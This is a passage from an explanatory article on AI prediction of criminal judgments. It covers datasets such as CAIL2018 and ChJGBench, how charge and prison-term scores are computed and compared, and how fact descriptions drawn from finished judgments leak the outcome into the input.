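# Reliability and validity of automated criminal-judgment prediction tested on court-case datasets

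## What criminal-judgment prediction is and what a high score is taken to show

Criminal-judgment prediction is the use of a computer program to work out what a court decided from a written account of a criminal case. It is the criminal branch of legal judgment prediction, a research field that combines law with natural language processing (the computer processing of human language). In the most common form of the task, the program receives a fact description, the part of a judgment that sets out what happened, and predicts the applicable article of the criminal code, the charge, and the prison term. Researchers then compare these predictions with the recorded decision. The predicted charge often matches the recorded one in more than nine cases out of ten, but this does not settle the harder question of whether a judge could rely on such a program.

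*CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the fact description begins "The Defendant Hu" and the recorded answer is Article 234 of the Chinese Criminal Law, the charge of intentional injury, and 12 months in prison. Researchers score the three parts separately, so a program that returned the right article and charge but a term of 20 months would be correct on two tasks and wrong on the third.

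The parts depend on one another, however. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, write the task as a sequence, F → A → C → S: certain statutory articles apply to the facts, those articles justify a charge, and the charge limits the sentence. A program can name the correct charge and still cite an article that does not support it. The sequence suits civil-law countries, where courts decide by applying a written code to the facts, and *How Does NLP Benefit Legal System* (2020) gives this as the reason the task matters so much in China, Japan, Germany and France.

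*A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traces attempts to predict court judgments to the 1950s, when researchers used regression to predict how the US Supreme Court would rule on the right to counsel. They described each case by 26 factual elements, fitted their equations to 14 cases and tested them on 14 others.

### How CAIL2018 was built

Much of the later work uses Chinese cases because Chinese courts have published millions of criminal judgments. Xiao and colleagues built a benchmark, a fixed dataset and scoring rule for comparing systems, from 5,730,302 criminal documents collected from China Judgments Online, the official repository. Chinese judgments have separate parts for the parties, the facts, the court's view and the result. This set layout let the researchers use the fact section as input and extract the articles, charge and term from the result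 with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. The extracted outcome is the case's label, the answer against which a prediction is scored.

They also removed notices, conciliation statements and other documents without a judgment, as well as every case with more than one defendant. They dropped charges and articles that occurred fewer than 30 times (their examples of rare charges are insulting the national flag and jailbreak), along with the first 102 articles of the Criminal Law, which they considered unrelated to specific charges. This left 2,676,075 cases, fewer than half of the original documents, covering 183 articles and 202 charges. They randomly divided these into a training set of 1,710,856 cases, from which a system learns, and a test set of 965,219, on which they scored it.

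Each cut simplified the task but also limited what the score measures. A high score on CAIL2018 is not evidence that a system can predict judgments in cases with several defendants, such as a robbery by three people. Kang and colleagues report that their system did worse when it had to identify which of several defendants had done what. The ten most common charges account for 79.0% of the remaining cases, and the ten rarest for 0.12%. Every case has a charge, and the dataset has no label for an acquittal.

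Researchers still use CAIL2018. Kang and colleagues (2026) tested on 30,000 of its cases, and Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, tested on 4,000. Kang and colleagues also built a newer Chinese collection from documents of 2024 to 2026, reasoning that CAIL2018 may no longer reflect recent cases and legal wording. *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), another Chinese collection, contains 3,462 judgments from 2019 to 2024, 1,022 of them criminal, and deliberately oversamples the rarer charges.

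### Datasets in other countries

Cui and colleagues counted 31 judgment-prediction datasets in six languages. What a percentage score on one of them means depends on what the label records, which often has nothing to do with guilt. The dataset in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (2019) holds about 11,500 non-criminal cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and its label records whether a human right was violated. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) covers some 85,000 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Between 16% and 26% of these, depending on the language, concern penal law, and even there the label records only whether the court approved or dismissed the request before it.

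The large Indian datasets are also about appeals. One of them, ILDC, contains 34,816 Supreme Court judgments from 1947 to April 2020, according to *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024). *NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama* (2024) introduced a dataset of 702,945 cases of all kinds from tribunals, district courts and higher courts, and reported a score of about 90% for predicting whether the appeal succeeded. *Vichara* (2026) uses part of ILDC and 3,044 appellate cases from another collection, PredEx; the label in both is "granted" or "dismissed". A Hindi dataset of 340,280 cases does come from criminal procedure, but it records bail decisions.

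*A Multi-Task Benchmark for Korean Legal Language Understanding and Judgement Prediction* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) includes a dataset of 10,500 first-instance criminal cases, each with one defendant and one charge. The cases come from seven offence categories, including fraud and drunk driving, and the system has to predict the fine or imprisonment. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) provides a rarer kind of dataset, made up of 3,412 real Korean cases that ended in acquittal.

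### Kinds of system

The simplest systems count words. A program turns each fact description into a list of numbers, one for each word or short phrase, with higher numbers for those that are frequent in that description and rare in others. Training then assigns every word or phrase a positive or negative weight for each charge, and the program predicts the charge with the highest total. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, used short word sequences and topics in this way and reached an average accuracy of 79% on 584 cases. On CAIL2018, a word-weighting classifier limited to 5,000 features got 94.0% of charges right. Such programs contain no representation of legal rules, so a score at that level does not by itself prove legal reasoning.

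Neural networks replace the counts with learned vectors, rows of numbers that place each word near words used in similar ways. Successive layers combine neighbouring words into larger patterns, and training adjusts all the numbers so that the output matches the labels more often. Later networks such as BERT train on general text first and then on judgments. A standard BERT model reads at most 512 word pieces, but more than half of the Swiss fact descriptions are longer. Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with a version that reads a text in segments and then combines them. Other researchers trained a single network to predict article, charge and term together, so that what it learned about one could help with the others.

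Large language models, general text-generating systems, can attempt the task without special legal training. Hu and colleagues gave nine of them the opening parts of each *ChJGBench* judgment with a few worked examples, had them write the reasoning and the decision, and used another model to extract the charge. Eight of the nine scored between 0.960 and 0.977 out of 1 on charges, but only 0.602 to 0.786 on the principal punishment and 0.476 to 0.611 on fines. Further training can bring much smaller models to a similar level on charges. Kang and colleagues first trained a model of three billion parameters on four-step explanations written by a larger one. They then rewarded it for matching the recorded outcome, including all four steps, and keeping the steps consistent. Its score on CAIL2018 charges, on a measure that gives rare and common charges equal weight, rose from 0.359 to 0.895. Jeong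 and Lee used no training and instead prompted one model to act as judge and defence lawyer in turn, with the lawyer contesting each step towards a conviction.

### Predicting a court and predicting a defendant

Judgment prediction is easily confused with risk assessment, which uses statistical tools to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. Later events, such as a new arrest, give some check on a risk tool's forecast, but a judgment-prediction system outputs a court's decision, which can be checked only against what a court wrote. Lu and colleagues accordingly list work on rearrest risk under decision support for prosecutors, separately from judgment prediction. Both kinds of tool can apply to the same bail hearing. A program trained on the Hindi cases outputs whether the court will grant bail, whereas a risk tool would estimate what the applicant will do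 once released.

Accuracy in judgment prediction means agreement with the courts' decisions, so if the courts in the training set sentenced one group of defendants too harshly, a perfectly accurate system would do so too.

### What researchers conclude from the scores

Researchers have drawn conclusions of very different strength about judgment prediction. Lu and colleagues describe it as a core benchmark for the legal reasoning ability of AI systems. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that judges and clerks might use such systems to review or prioritize cases. Cui and colleagues expect the systems to relieve overworked professionals, and point to 38 million pending cases in India and to attorneys in Louisiana who handle up to 50 cases a day, with one to five minutes to prepare each. These caseloads show that courts need help, but whether a given program is good enough to provide it is a separate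 question.

Few researchers have proposed to replace the judge. When the 79% result for the European Court of Human Rights became news, the press release *AI predicts outcomes of human rights trials* (2016) presented the method as the first to predict the outcomes of a major international court. But it also quoted the researchers as saying "We don't see AI replacing judges or lawyers", and they had in mind a tool for finding patterns in cases. Warnings from 2026 are blunter. Hu and colleagues write in *ChJGBench* that benchmark performance is not evidence of readiness for deployment, and Kang and colleagues rule out autonomous use of their system. Even when a system only assists, a judge who reads a suggested charge or sentence before deciding has to know how far to trust the suggestion.

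Reliability is the degree to which a system gives the same answer when nothing legally relevant has changed, such as when someone reruns a case or rewords a sentence without altering the facts. A program that answered "theft, six months" to every case would be perfectly reliable but useless. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim based on it, so it depends on both the score and the claim. A score of 97% may be good evidence that a program can sort convictions by charge but poor evidence that it can tell who should be convicted.

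In everyday speech, a "reliable" system is one that people can safely depend on, which involves both technical reliability and validity, among other things. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a similarly broad standard for court use. The standard covers correct results, sound legal reasoning, and trustworthiness, which includes fairness and robustness. By this standard, a system may be unfit for deployment even when its answer and reasoning both appear correct.

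### From a score to use by a judge

To get from a benchmark score to the conclusion that judges should use a system, one has to accept a chain of eight claims.

1. The metric reflects the errors that matter. An average treats a confusion between two neighbouring charges like a far graver mistake. It can also hide whole categories: on CAIL2018 a program that knew only the ten most common charges could be right in up to 79.0% of cases.

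2. The input exists before the decision. A judge needs help while the case is open, but the usual fact description comes from the finished judgment, which is why critics deny that most of these studies predict anything. Niklaus and colleagues note that Swiss courts draft the facts together with the legal reasoning and often word them to support it.

3. The labels are right. The extraction must have copied the outcome correctly from the judgment, and the judgment must itself have been correct. A system that reproduces a wrongful conviction earns the same credit as one that reproduces a sound one.

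4. The data represent innocent defendants. Prosecutors drop many weak cases before trial, and Lu and colleagues cite an acquittal rate below 0.1% in Chinese public prosecutions since 2010. Without acquittals in the test set nobody can compute the false guilty rate, the share of defendants with a not-guilty label whom the system calls guilty.

5. The test cases are new to the system. Courts publish their judgments online, and developers of language models train on online text. Hu and colleagues removed duplicates from *ChJGBench* but could not establish whether the models had already met its cases, or close relatives of them, in training.

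6. The result holds in other courts and other years. Laws change, and judges differ. In French child-custody rulings, a civil matter, Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, found that programs trained on one judge's decisions predicted that judge better than a program trained on many judges, and that the patterns did not transfer to others.

7. The answer is stable. Over three runs of *ChJGBench* the charge scores of the eight stronger models hardly moved, with standard deviations of at most 0.004. But that is the stability of an average, which can stay the same while the answers for individual defendants change places.

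8. Using the system improves decisions. A benchmark compares a program with past judgments and has no judge in it. In court a person reads the output, and may follow a wrong suggestion or set aside a right one. What counts is whether judges decide better with the program than without it.

Some uses don't require all eight claims to hold. A scholar looking for patterns in decided cases can use fact descriptions that courts wrote after the decision, because the scholar is studying decisions already made. A clerk sorting incoming files needs a program that works on the documents available at filing, but an error in the predicted prison term may do little harm. A judge who consults a program on guilt or sentence needs all eight to hold, and a higher score on predicting charges cannot make up for it if any of them fails.

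## How predictions of charges and prison terms are scored

Researchers score predictions of charges and prison terms differently because a charge is a category and a prison term is a quantity. A prediction of fraud either matches the recorded charge or does not. If the court gave 12 months, a prediction of 11 months is wrong, but much less wrong than a prediction of five years. Researchers can combine such errors into a single number in several ways, and the same predictions can get very different scores depending on the method.

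### Accuracy, precision, recall and macro-F1

Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of cases. The other common measures look at one charge at a time. For theft, say, the true positives (TP) are the cases in which both the program and the court said theft. The false positives (FP) are those in which only the program said it, and the false negatives (FN) are those in which only the court did. Zhong, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Overview of CAIL2018*, the report on a public competition held with that dataset, use the standard definitions:

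- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is how often the program is right when it names a charge, and recall is the share of that charge's cases that it finds. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. Macro-precision, macro-recall and macro-F1 are averages over all charges, with each charge weighted equally. The "micro" versions are calculated from counts added up across all charges. If every case has one charge and the program names one, each mistake adds one false positive and one false negative, so micro-F1 equals accuracy.

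Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases: 900 thefts, 90 frauds and 10 cases of a rare charge. A program that always predicts theft is 90% accurate. Its recall is 100% for theft and zero for the other two charges, so its macro-recall, the average of the three, is 33%.

A program that correctly identifies nine-tenths of the cases under each charge would get 810 thefts, 81 frauds and 9 of the rare cases right, which is also 900 in total. In this example, it mistakes 60 of the remaining 90 thefts for fraud and 30 for the rare charge, and it labels the 9 frauds and 1 rare case it misses as theft.

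| Program | Accuracy | Macro-precision | Macro-recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "theft" | 90% | 30% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Finds nine-tenths of each charge | 90% | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |

Accuracy does not distinguish these programs. Recall alone would overstate the better one's performance, because recall does not count wrong predictions of the rare charge. The program predicts that charge 39 times and is right only 9 times, so about three in four of those predictions are wrong.

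Macro averages are unstable when a charge is rare. With only ten cases of the rare charge, getting one more or one fewer right changes macro-recall by more than three percentage points. Like accuracy, macro averages also give every confusion between charges the same weight. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguish Confusion in Legal Judgment Prediction via Revised Relation Knowledge*, give the example of two Chinese bribery offences that differ mainly in whether the person who took the money worked for the state or for a company. Mixing them up lowers a program's score as much as mistaking bribery for robbery.

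Even the definition of "accuracy" needs checking. The survey by Cui and colleagues defines it with a formula that also counts true negatives, the charges that a program correctly did not name. A program that names the wrong charge out of 202 still correctly leaves out 200 others, so it would score 99% even if it got every case wrong. Researchers evidently do not calculate accuracy this way, since many report figures far below 99%.

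### The 2018 baselines

Xiao and colleagues published results for three simple systems when they released CAIL2018. The systems were the word-weighting classifier, FastText (a quick classifier based on short word sequences), and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which scans a text for short patterns of words.

| System | Charge accuracy | Charge macro-precision | Charge macro-recall | Prison-term accuracy | Prison-term macro-recall |
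|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 94.3% | 50.9% | 39.7% | 74.6% | 24.5% |
| Word-weighting classifier | 94.0% | 73.9% | 56.2% | 75.4% | 46.1% |
| CNN | 97.6% | 37.0% | 21.4% | 78.2% | 36.1% |

The CNN has the highest accuracy on charges but by far the lowest macro-recall, at 21.4% over 202 charges. A program would score about the same if it found every case of 43 charges and none of the cases of the other 159. The CNN's results were surely not divided so neatly, but it must have missed most cases of a great many charges.

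A model could get the rare charges wrong and lose little accuracy, because ten charges account for 79.0% of the cases. The ten rarest would make up only about 1,160 of the 965,219 test cases if the random split kept the proportions, so missing all of them would lower accuracy by about 0.12 percentage points. The 97.6% figure is therefore almost no guide to how well the model predicts charges for a defendant accused of one of the rarer offences.

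In the competition that followed, Zhong and colleagues scored predictions of charges and articles by averaging micro-F1 and macro-F1, so that a team could not win on common charges alone. Many teams responded by training their programs on extra copies of rare cases or on fewer common ones. On a final test of 35,922 cases, the best charge system reached a micro-F1 of 0.962 and a macro-F1 of 0.836. These scores are much closer together than the CNN's, but the gap shows that rare charges were still harder to predict.

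### Scoring a number of months

The strictest rule for prison terms is exact match, which counts a prediction as correct only if it gives the recorded number of months. A looser rule, which Cui and colleagues call error-tolerant accuracy, counts any prediction within a chosen percentage of the recorded term.

More often, researchers divide prison terms into intervals, or bins, and count a prediction as correct if it falls in the same bin as the recorded sentence. Xu and colleagues use 11 bins. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ten, and describes the usual division as starting with six months or less, 6–9 months and 9–12 months and ending with more than ten years. One older dataset in the survey has only five classes: no punishment, criminal detention (a short form of custody), imprisonment of up to one year, one to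 three years, and three years or more.

Scores depend a good deal on where the interval boundaries fall. A prediction of 8 months for a 10-month sentence counts as wrong under Chen and colleagues' division but correct under the five-class one. A prediction of 20 years for an 11-year sentence counts as correct under both. Zhong and colleagues report that the choice of intervals strongly affected results in the competition. Most teams still used intervals because simple linear regression, which predicts the number directly, did worse.

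Other measures give partial credit. The competition used log distance:

d = |log(recorded months + 1) − log(predicted months + 1)|

The logarithm makes the distance depend on the ratio of the two terms rather than the difference in months, and the added 1 allows for a term of zero. A prediction earned 1 point if d was at most 0.2. Above that, it earned 0.8 points for d up to 0.4, 0.6 for d up to 0.6, 0.4 for d up to 0.8, 0.2 for d up to 1, and nothing for larger values. With natural logarithms, any prediction within roughly a fifth of the recorded term earns the full point.

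In *ChJGBench*, Hu and colleagues use a formula based on relative error for fines, and apply it to prison months as well:

score = 1 − |a − b| / max(a, b)

Here a is the predicted amount and b is the recorded amount. The formula amounts to dividing the smaller number by the larger. A prediction of 12 months scores 0.5 if the court gave 6 months, and a prediction of 120 months scores 0.95 if the court gave 114, although both predictions are six months too long.

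Kang and colleagues measure the error against the recorded sentence alone, with the score exp(−3 × |predicted − recorded| / recorded). This starts at 1 for a perfect prediction and falls off steeply. Applied to the same predictions, the three rules give quite different marks:

| Recorded term | Predicted term | Competition score | *ChJGBench* score | Kang and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
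| 6 months | 12 months | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 12 months | 6 months | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 12 months | 18 months | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 114 months | 120 months | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Under the *ChJGBench* formula, a program that doubled every prison term and one that halved every term would both score 0.5, although they would affect defendants very differently. When errors are counted in months, the formula gives higher scores to predictions that are too long than to those that are too short. For a 12-month term, a prediction six months too long scores 0.67 and one six months too short scores 0.50. Kang and colleagues' rule scores those two predictions equally, but gives a doubled term a much lower score than a halved one. None of the three scores shows whether a program tends to be too harsh or too lenient. The average error in months would show this if excess months were counted as positive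 and missing months as negative.

For life imprisonment and death, which have no fixed length, *ChJGBench* scores a prediction 1 if it matches the recorded punishment and 0 if it does not. A prediction of 20 years for a life sentence therefore scores 0, while a prediction of 10 years for a 20-year sentence scores 0.5. Terms of imprisonment, criminal detention and public surveillance (a sentence served under supervision in the community) are all expressed in months, so under the formula as written, a prediction of six months of surveillance would score 1 when the recorded sentence was six months in prison.

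### Current scores

Papers from 2026 report high scores for predicting charges and much lower scores for predicting prison terms, but almost every paper uses a different test. *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to look up statutes, precedents and sentencing guidelines before answering, and tested it on cases sampled evenly across charges so that common offences could not dominate. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested its own model and several larger ones on *ChJGBench* and on LawBench, an older collection of Chinese legal tasks. The table gives the best scores in each paper, so the charge and prison-term scores in a row may come from different systems.

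| Source | Test cases | Charges | Prison terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | *ChJGBench*, 1,022 criminal cases | F1 0.977 | 0.786 (smaller term divided by larger) |
| Kang and colleagues | 20,396 cases from 2024–2026 | macro-F1 0.928 | 0.551 (exponential score) |
| Kang and colleagues | 30,000 cases from CAIL2018 | macro-F1 0.897 | 0.521 (exponential score) |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 cases from CAIL2018, balanced by charge | accuracy 79.4%, macro-F1 0.719 | accuracy 22.1% |
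| Yang and colleagues | 2,000 cases with several defendants, balanced by charge | accuracy 84.4%, macro-F1 0.851 | accuracy 25.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | about 8,200 cases from CAIL2018 | not reported | accuracy 46.2% (ten bins) |
| Hu, Xiao and colleagues | LawBench | 0.666 | 0.891 (log distance, rescaled) |

Hu and colleagues calculate the F1 of 0.977 in the first row by comparing the set of charges predicted for a defendant with the recorded set. A program that names only theft when the court recorded theft and fraud has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. This is not a macro-F1, so common charges count for more than rare ones, although *ChJGBench* oversamples the rarer ones. Kang and colleagues' lower score of 0.928 is an average over charges, which is a harder test in that respect.

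If every prediction were equally far off, a sentence score of 0.786 on *ChJGBench* would mean predicting about nine and a half months, or just over 15, for a 12-month sentence. Kang and colleagues' 0.551 would mean an error of about 20%, or two and a half months on the same sentence. But errors vary from case to case. A score of 0.551 could also come from a program that was exactly right in 55% of cases and very far off in the rest, a difference that would matter to a judge.

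Qwen3-8B, a fairly small general-purpose language model, can appear good or bad at predicting prison terms depending on the test. Hu, Xiao and colleagues report scores of 0.837 in LawBench and 0.727 in *ChJGBench*. Chen and colleagues found the model right in 11.4% of cases when it answered at once and 20.6% when it reasoned first, and Yang and colleagues report 8.7%.

Prison terms are harder to predict than charges, partly because the deciding rule is often missing from both the facts and the criminal code. Chen and colleagues describe a man in Hunan province who obtained 50,000 yuan by pretending to own timber. The code sets a term of up to three years for fraud involving a "large" amount and three to ten years for a "huge" one. Hunan's sentencing guidelines class 50,000 yuan as "huge". Because the man had confessed and the victim had forgiven him, the court gave him three years, the bottom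 of the range. Chen and colleagues' system searched the provincial guidelines and also predicted three years. An earlier system that used only statutes and precedents predicted one to two years.

These results do not show the limit of what AI can do. The general-purpose models in the comparisons, such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, already have successors. Kang, Yang and Chen and their colleagues all built their systems on small models, with eight billion parameters or fewer.

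### Why prison-term accuracy fell from 78% to 46%

In 2018, Xiao and colleagues reported accuracies from 74.6% (FastText) to 78% for predicting prison terms. Eight years later, Chen and colleagues reported 46.2% on cases from the same dataset and presented it as the best result so far. Both papers report accuracy, so a different formula does not explain the gap.

Scores fell because the test changed, not because the systems got worse. Chen and colleagues ran older methods on their own test. A word-weighting classifier of the type that had scored 75.4% in 2018 scored 42.1%, and a CNN, the type that had scored 78.2%, scored 39.4%. On the same test, the new system scored about four percentage points higher than the classifier.

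The 2018 results came from the full CAIL2018 dataset. Chen and colleagues drew 82,138 cases from two smaller parts of it, using about 66,000 for training and a tenth for testing. They removed death sentences, life sentences, terms of zero, and cases with more than one charge or applicable article, which left 42 charges. They sorted prison terms into ten bins, whereas Xiao and colleagues do not state which classes they used.

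Xu and colleagues ran the same methods, with the same number of bins, on two parts of CAIL2018, which helps show how much the choice of cases matters. A CNN got 35.4% of prison terms right on the smaller part, which has 101,619 training cases, and 55.4% on the larger, which has 1.59 million. Its charge accuracy rose from 82.4% to 95.7%, but its macro-F1 on charges rose only from 0.796 to 0.814. That would make sense if the larger part contained more of the common, easy cases, though the extra training data must have helped too.

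Three of these papers trained and tested the pre-trained network BERT, each on a different selection from CAIL2018.

| Selection from CAIL2018 | BERT, charge accuracy | BERT, charge macro-F1 | BERT, prison-term accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, larger part | 97.1% | 0.894 | 60.4% |
| Xu and colleagues, smaller part | 87.5% | 0.857 | 41.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | not reported | not reported | 42.3% |
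| Yang and colleagues, balanced by charge | 76.4% | 0.687 | 19.2% |

In the prison-term column, scores for BERT on CAIL2018 range from 19% to 60%. The papers may use different versions of BERT and different classes of prison term, so the table does not isolate a single cause. The range still shows that an accuracy figure for CAIL2018 is not meaningful unless the reader knows which cases were in the test.

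Some of the gap remains unexplained. Xu and colleagues' CNN had nearly as much training data on the larger part as the 2018 CNN, but scored 23 points lower on prison terms. The most likely reason is that the 2018 classes were broader, but nobody can confirm this without a list of those classes.

The best prison-term score in the 2018 competition, 77.70, is an average of partial credits on the log-distance scale. A system could reach it without predicting a single term exactly right, so it is not directly comparable to the CNN's 78.2%.

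### What a guess would score

A score for predicting prison terms means little without a baseline, and the obvious one is a program that identifies the charge and always predicts the most common sentence for it. If 60% of the sentences for an offence fell into one range, this program would be right 60% of the time on that offence without considering the sum stolen, the injuries or a confession.

None of the papers in the table of current scores includes this comparison among its main results. Kang and colleagues calculated the average and spread of sentences for each charge in their training data, but they used these figures to reward their model for plausible answers, not to make predictions to compare with the model's.

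The nearest substitute is the word-weighting classifier, which at least uses the facts of the case. In Chen and colleagues' test, it scored 42.1%, compared with 38.1% for a general language model with 235 billion parameters and 46.2% for the new system. The gap between the classifier and the new system was smaller on macro-F1, at 0.267 against 0.288. The new system had a clearer lead on a separate collection of 1,698 cases with much longer descriptions of the facts, where it scored 44.3% and the classifier 33.2%. In Yang and colleagues' balanced test, the best conventional classifier predicted 20.5% of prison terms correctly and the new system 22.1%. That difference of 16 cases in 1,000 could easily be due to chance.

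Such a comparison is even more important for measures that give partial credit. If three defendants were sentenced to 6, 12 and 24 months, a program that always answered "12 months" would score 0.5, 1 and 0.5 under the *ChJGBench* formula, an average of 0.67, without reading anything. That average is within the range of the nine models that Hu and colleagues tested. Real sentences are spread differently, so a constant answer might score higher or lower on the actual cases. Until someone calculates that score, no one can tell how much of the best model's 0.786 comes from reading the case.

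## The input: facts written by the court that decided the case

The fact descriptions in CAIL2018 come from finished judgments, which do not exist while a case is open. A lawyer or judge who wanted a forecast would have to give the program other documents, such as an indictment, witness statements or a police file. A score on the court's text does not show how well the program would perform on those documents.

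### How a fact description comes about

A criminal case often begins with conflicting accounts. Suppose two men fight outside a bar and one ends up with a broken jaw. He tells the police that the other man attacked him without warning, and the other man says he was defending himself. A witness is sure in her first statement about who threw the first punch, but she is less sure in court. The evidence also includes a medical report and a video that starts too late to show the first punch.

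The court then settles the facts from the evidence and the parties' arguments and applies the law to those facts, as *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) explains. To settle the facts, the judge has to decide whom to believe. If the judge rejects the claim of self-defence, the judgment may record only that the defendant punched the victim in the face and broke his jaw. The hardest question in the case was who threw the first punch, but that dispute may take up one line of the description or none.

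Medvedeva and McBride (2023) point out in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that courts deal only with facts that bear on the legal rules they consider relevant. A judge's choice of rule therefore largely determines which facts the judgment describes. Each side also keeps revising its account in reply to the other's, and witnesses may change their earlier statements at the hearing. As a result, the facts in a judgment can differ in both substance and wording from any earlier account.

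In a rent dispute from Liu and colleagues' data, a landlord sued a restaurant for about 142,000 yuan. The restaurant submitted a closure notice and a chat record to prove that it had left on 31 May 2023, but the landlord submitted evidence that it had still not left on 7 July. The judge found that the restaurant had stayed into July and owed rent for June, and awarded the landlord about 36,000 yuan. A program that reads the judge's findings does not have to work out whether the restaurant left in May, as it would if it read only the evidence.

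Newer datasets have the same kind of input. Kang and colleagues followed the CAIL2018 method when they built their dataset of 2024 to 2026 cases. They note that Chinese judgments mix procedure, facts and the court's decisions in free text, and they needed collaborators with legal training to separate the three.

### How selection and wording reveal the outcome

Leakage occurs when the input contains information about the answer that would not be available in real use. The crudest form is to "predict" a verdict from the final judgment that contains it, which *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) criticises some studies for doing. CAIL2018 avoids this by using only the fact section, but that section can still reveal a good deal about the outcome.

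The facts in a judgment depend partly on what the court chose to include. *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025) analyses a Chinese judgment whose fact section describes the victim's injury as a "second-degree minor injury". This is a grade on a legal scale that the court had accepted by the time it wrote the judgment, but that the defence might still have contested before the trial.

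The wording of a fact section can be just as revealing. Lu and colleagues studied decisions by Chinese prosecutors and found that some fact sections included a statement that the evidence was lawfully collected and sufficient to establish the alleged facts. A program given this statement can rule out a decision to drop the case for lack of evidence. The researchers used a language model to flag such passages, and two legal experts then removed them. But the experts also added details where a fact section was too brief to support the recorded decision. Because they knew the outcome, their additions can bring back the kind of information they removed.

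Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much wording that hints at the outcome helps a program predict it. They used 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers and is not a criminal court. The program predicted whether each claim won, lost or ended some other way from a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, which a language model had written under instructions to leave out the outcome. Human experts still found wording that hinted at the result in 289 of the 1,128 test claims (25.6%).

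The researchers then took a simple classifier that used 5,000 three-word phrases and had a language model pick out the phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome. The model picked 200, including "respondents failed to". The researchers tested the classifier with and without those 200 phrases.

| Phrases available to the classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 0.623 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 0.561 |
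| All 5,000 in training, but not the 200 in testing | 0.609 |
| All except the 200, removed before training | 0.616 |

With only 4% of the phrases, the classifier nearly matched its full score and beat two legal experts, who scored about 0.51 after reading the same summaries. But its score barely fell when it was trained without those phrases. Watson and colleagues conclude that programs use such shortcuts when they are available, but can also find useful information without them. This is the best evidence against dismissing all work on finished judgments.

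Deleting phrases that reveal the outcome works only if the list of phrases is good. A law professor and a doctoral candidate checked 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them. The language model agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on only 53%, little better than chance. One phrase given as an example of leakage, "unauthorised deduction from", is also part of the ordinary name of a claim about unpaid wages, so it may indicate the type of claim rather than who won. The list may well omit other revealing phrases too. Deleting phrases also cannot restore the facts that the tribunal left out.

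### How few studies use earlier documents

Medvedeva and McBride looked for English-language papers from 2014 to August 2023 that reported experiments on predicting court decisions. They found 171, of which 78 used Chinese cases. They checked each paper's description of its data to see whether the input would have been available before the judgment. Only 12 papers, about 7%, met this condition, and seven of those used text. Three more might have met it, but their data were private, so the reviewers could not tell.

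The 12 papers cover nine courts, and Medvedeva and McBride put their accuracy between 56% and 79%. Some of the programs read complaints, legal briefs or the decision of a lower court. Others used no text, including the one that reached 79%, in a study that added data on weather and news trends. Papers with unsuitable data reported up to 99% for French courts and 98% for the European Court of Human Rights. The two groups of papers deal with different courts and questions, so the gap between them does not measure how much the court's own text helps. But almost all of the field's best-known scores come from a task that no one faces before a judgment.

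The review lists CAIL2018 among the benchmarks that are "of little or no assistance" for predicting future judgments. Medvedeva and McBride accept training on finished judgments if the test uses information from before the decision. They think the safest test would be to collect the inputs while cases are pending and then wait for the courts to decide.

Their criticism has not changed the usual practice. Medvedeva (2025), in *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, made the same criticism of systems that also explain their predictions. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) introduced an Indian dataset built from about 16,000 judgments, in which law students had marked the factual passages. The paper describes the task as close to that of a judge who must form an opinion before hearing all the arguments. Removing the court's reasoning makes the task more realistic, but the remaining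 passages come from the finished judgment.

### What happens without the court's facts

To measure how much programs gain from using facts in the final judgment, researchers have to test them on the same court with facts written before the decision as well. Medvedeva and McBride cite a 2021 study that did this for the European Court of Human Rights, which is not a criminal court. The best model reached an F1 of 0.92 on facts from final judgments, but 0.64 on facts that the court published soon after receiving the application.

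Watson and colleagues note two likely reasons for the drop. The earlier text reveals less about the outcome, but it may also lack legally relevant information that emerged later. Comparing the two scores does not show how much each reason contributes. Both apply to anyone who wants a forecast before the judgment, so 0.64 is the relevant score for that use. The court prepared even the earlier text, drawing on the applicants' submissions, and did so only for applications it had accepted.

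Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison on 657 Chinese civil cases of ten kinds, including inheritance, house leases and unpaid wages. Language models predicted whether the court would fully support, partly support or reject each claim. The researchers gave the models either the evidence or the facts as the court had found them. In a third version, the models first predicted the facts from the evidence and then used those predicted facts to predict the court's decision. The table shows how often the four general-purpose models were right.

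| Model | Evidence | Evidence and predicted facts | Court's facts |
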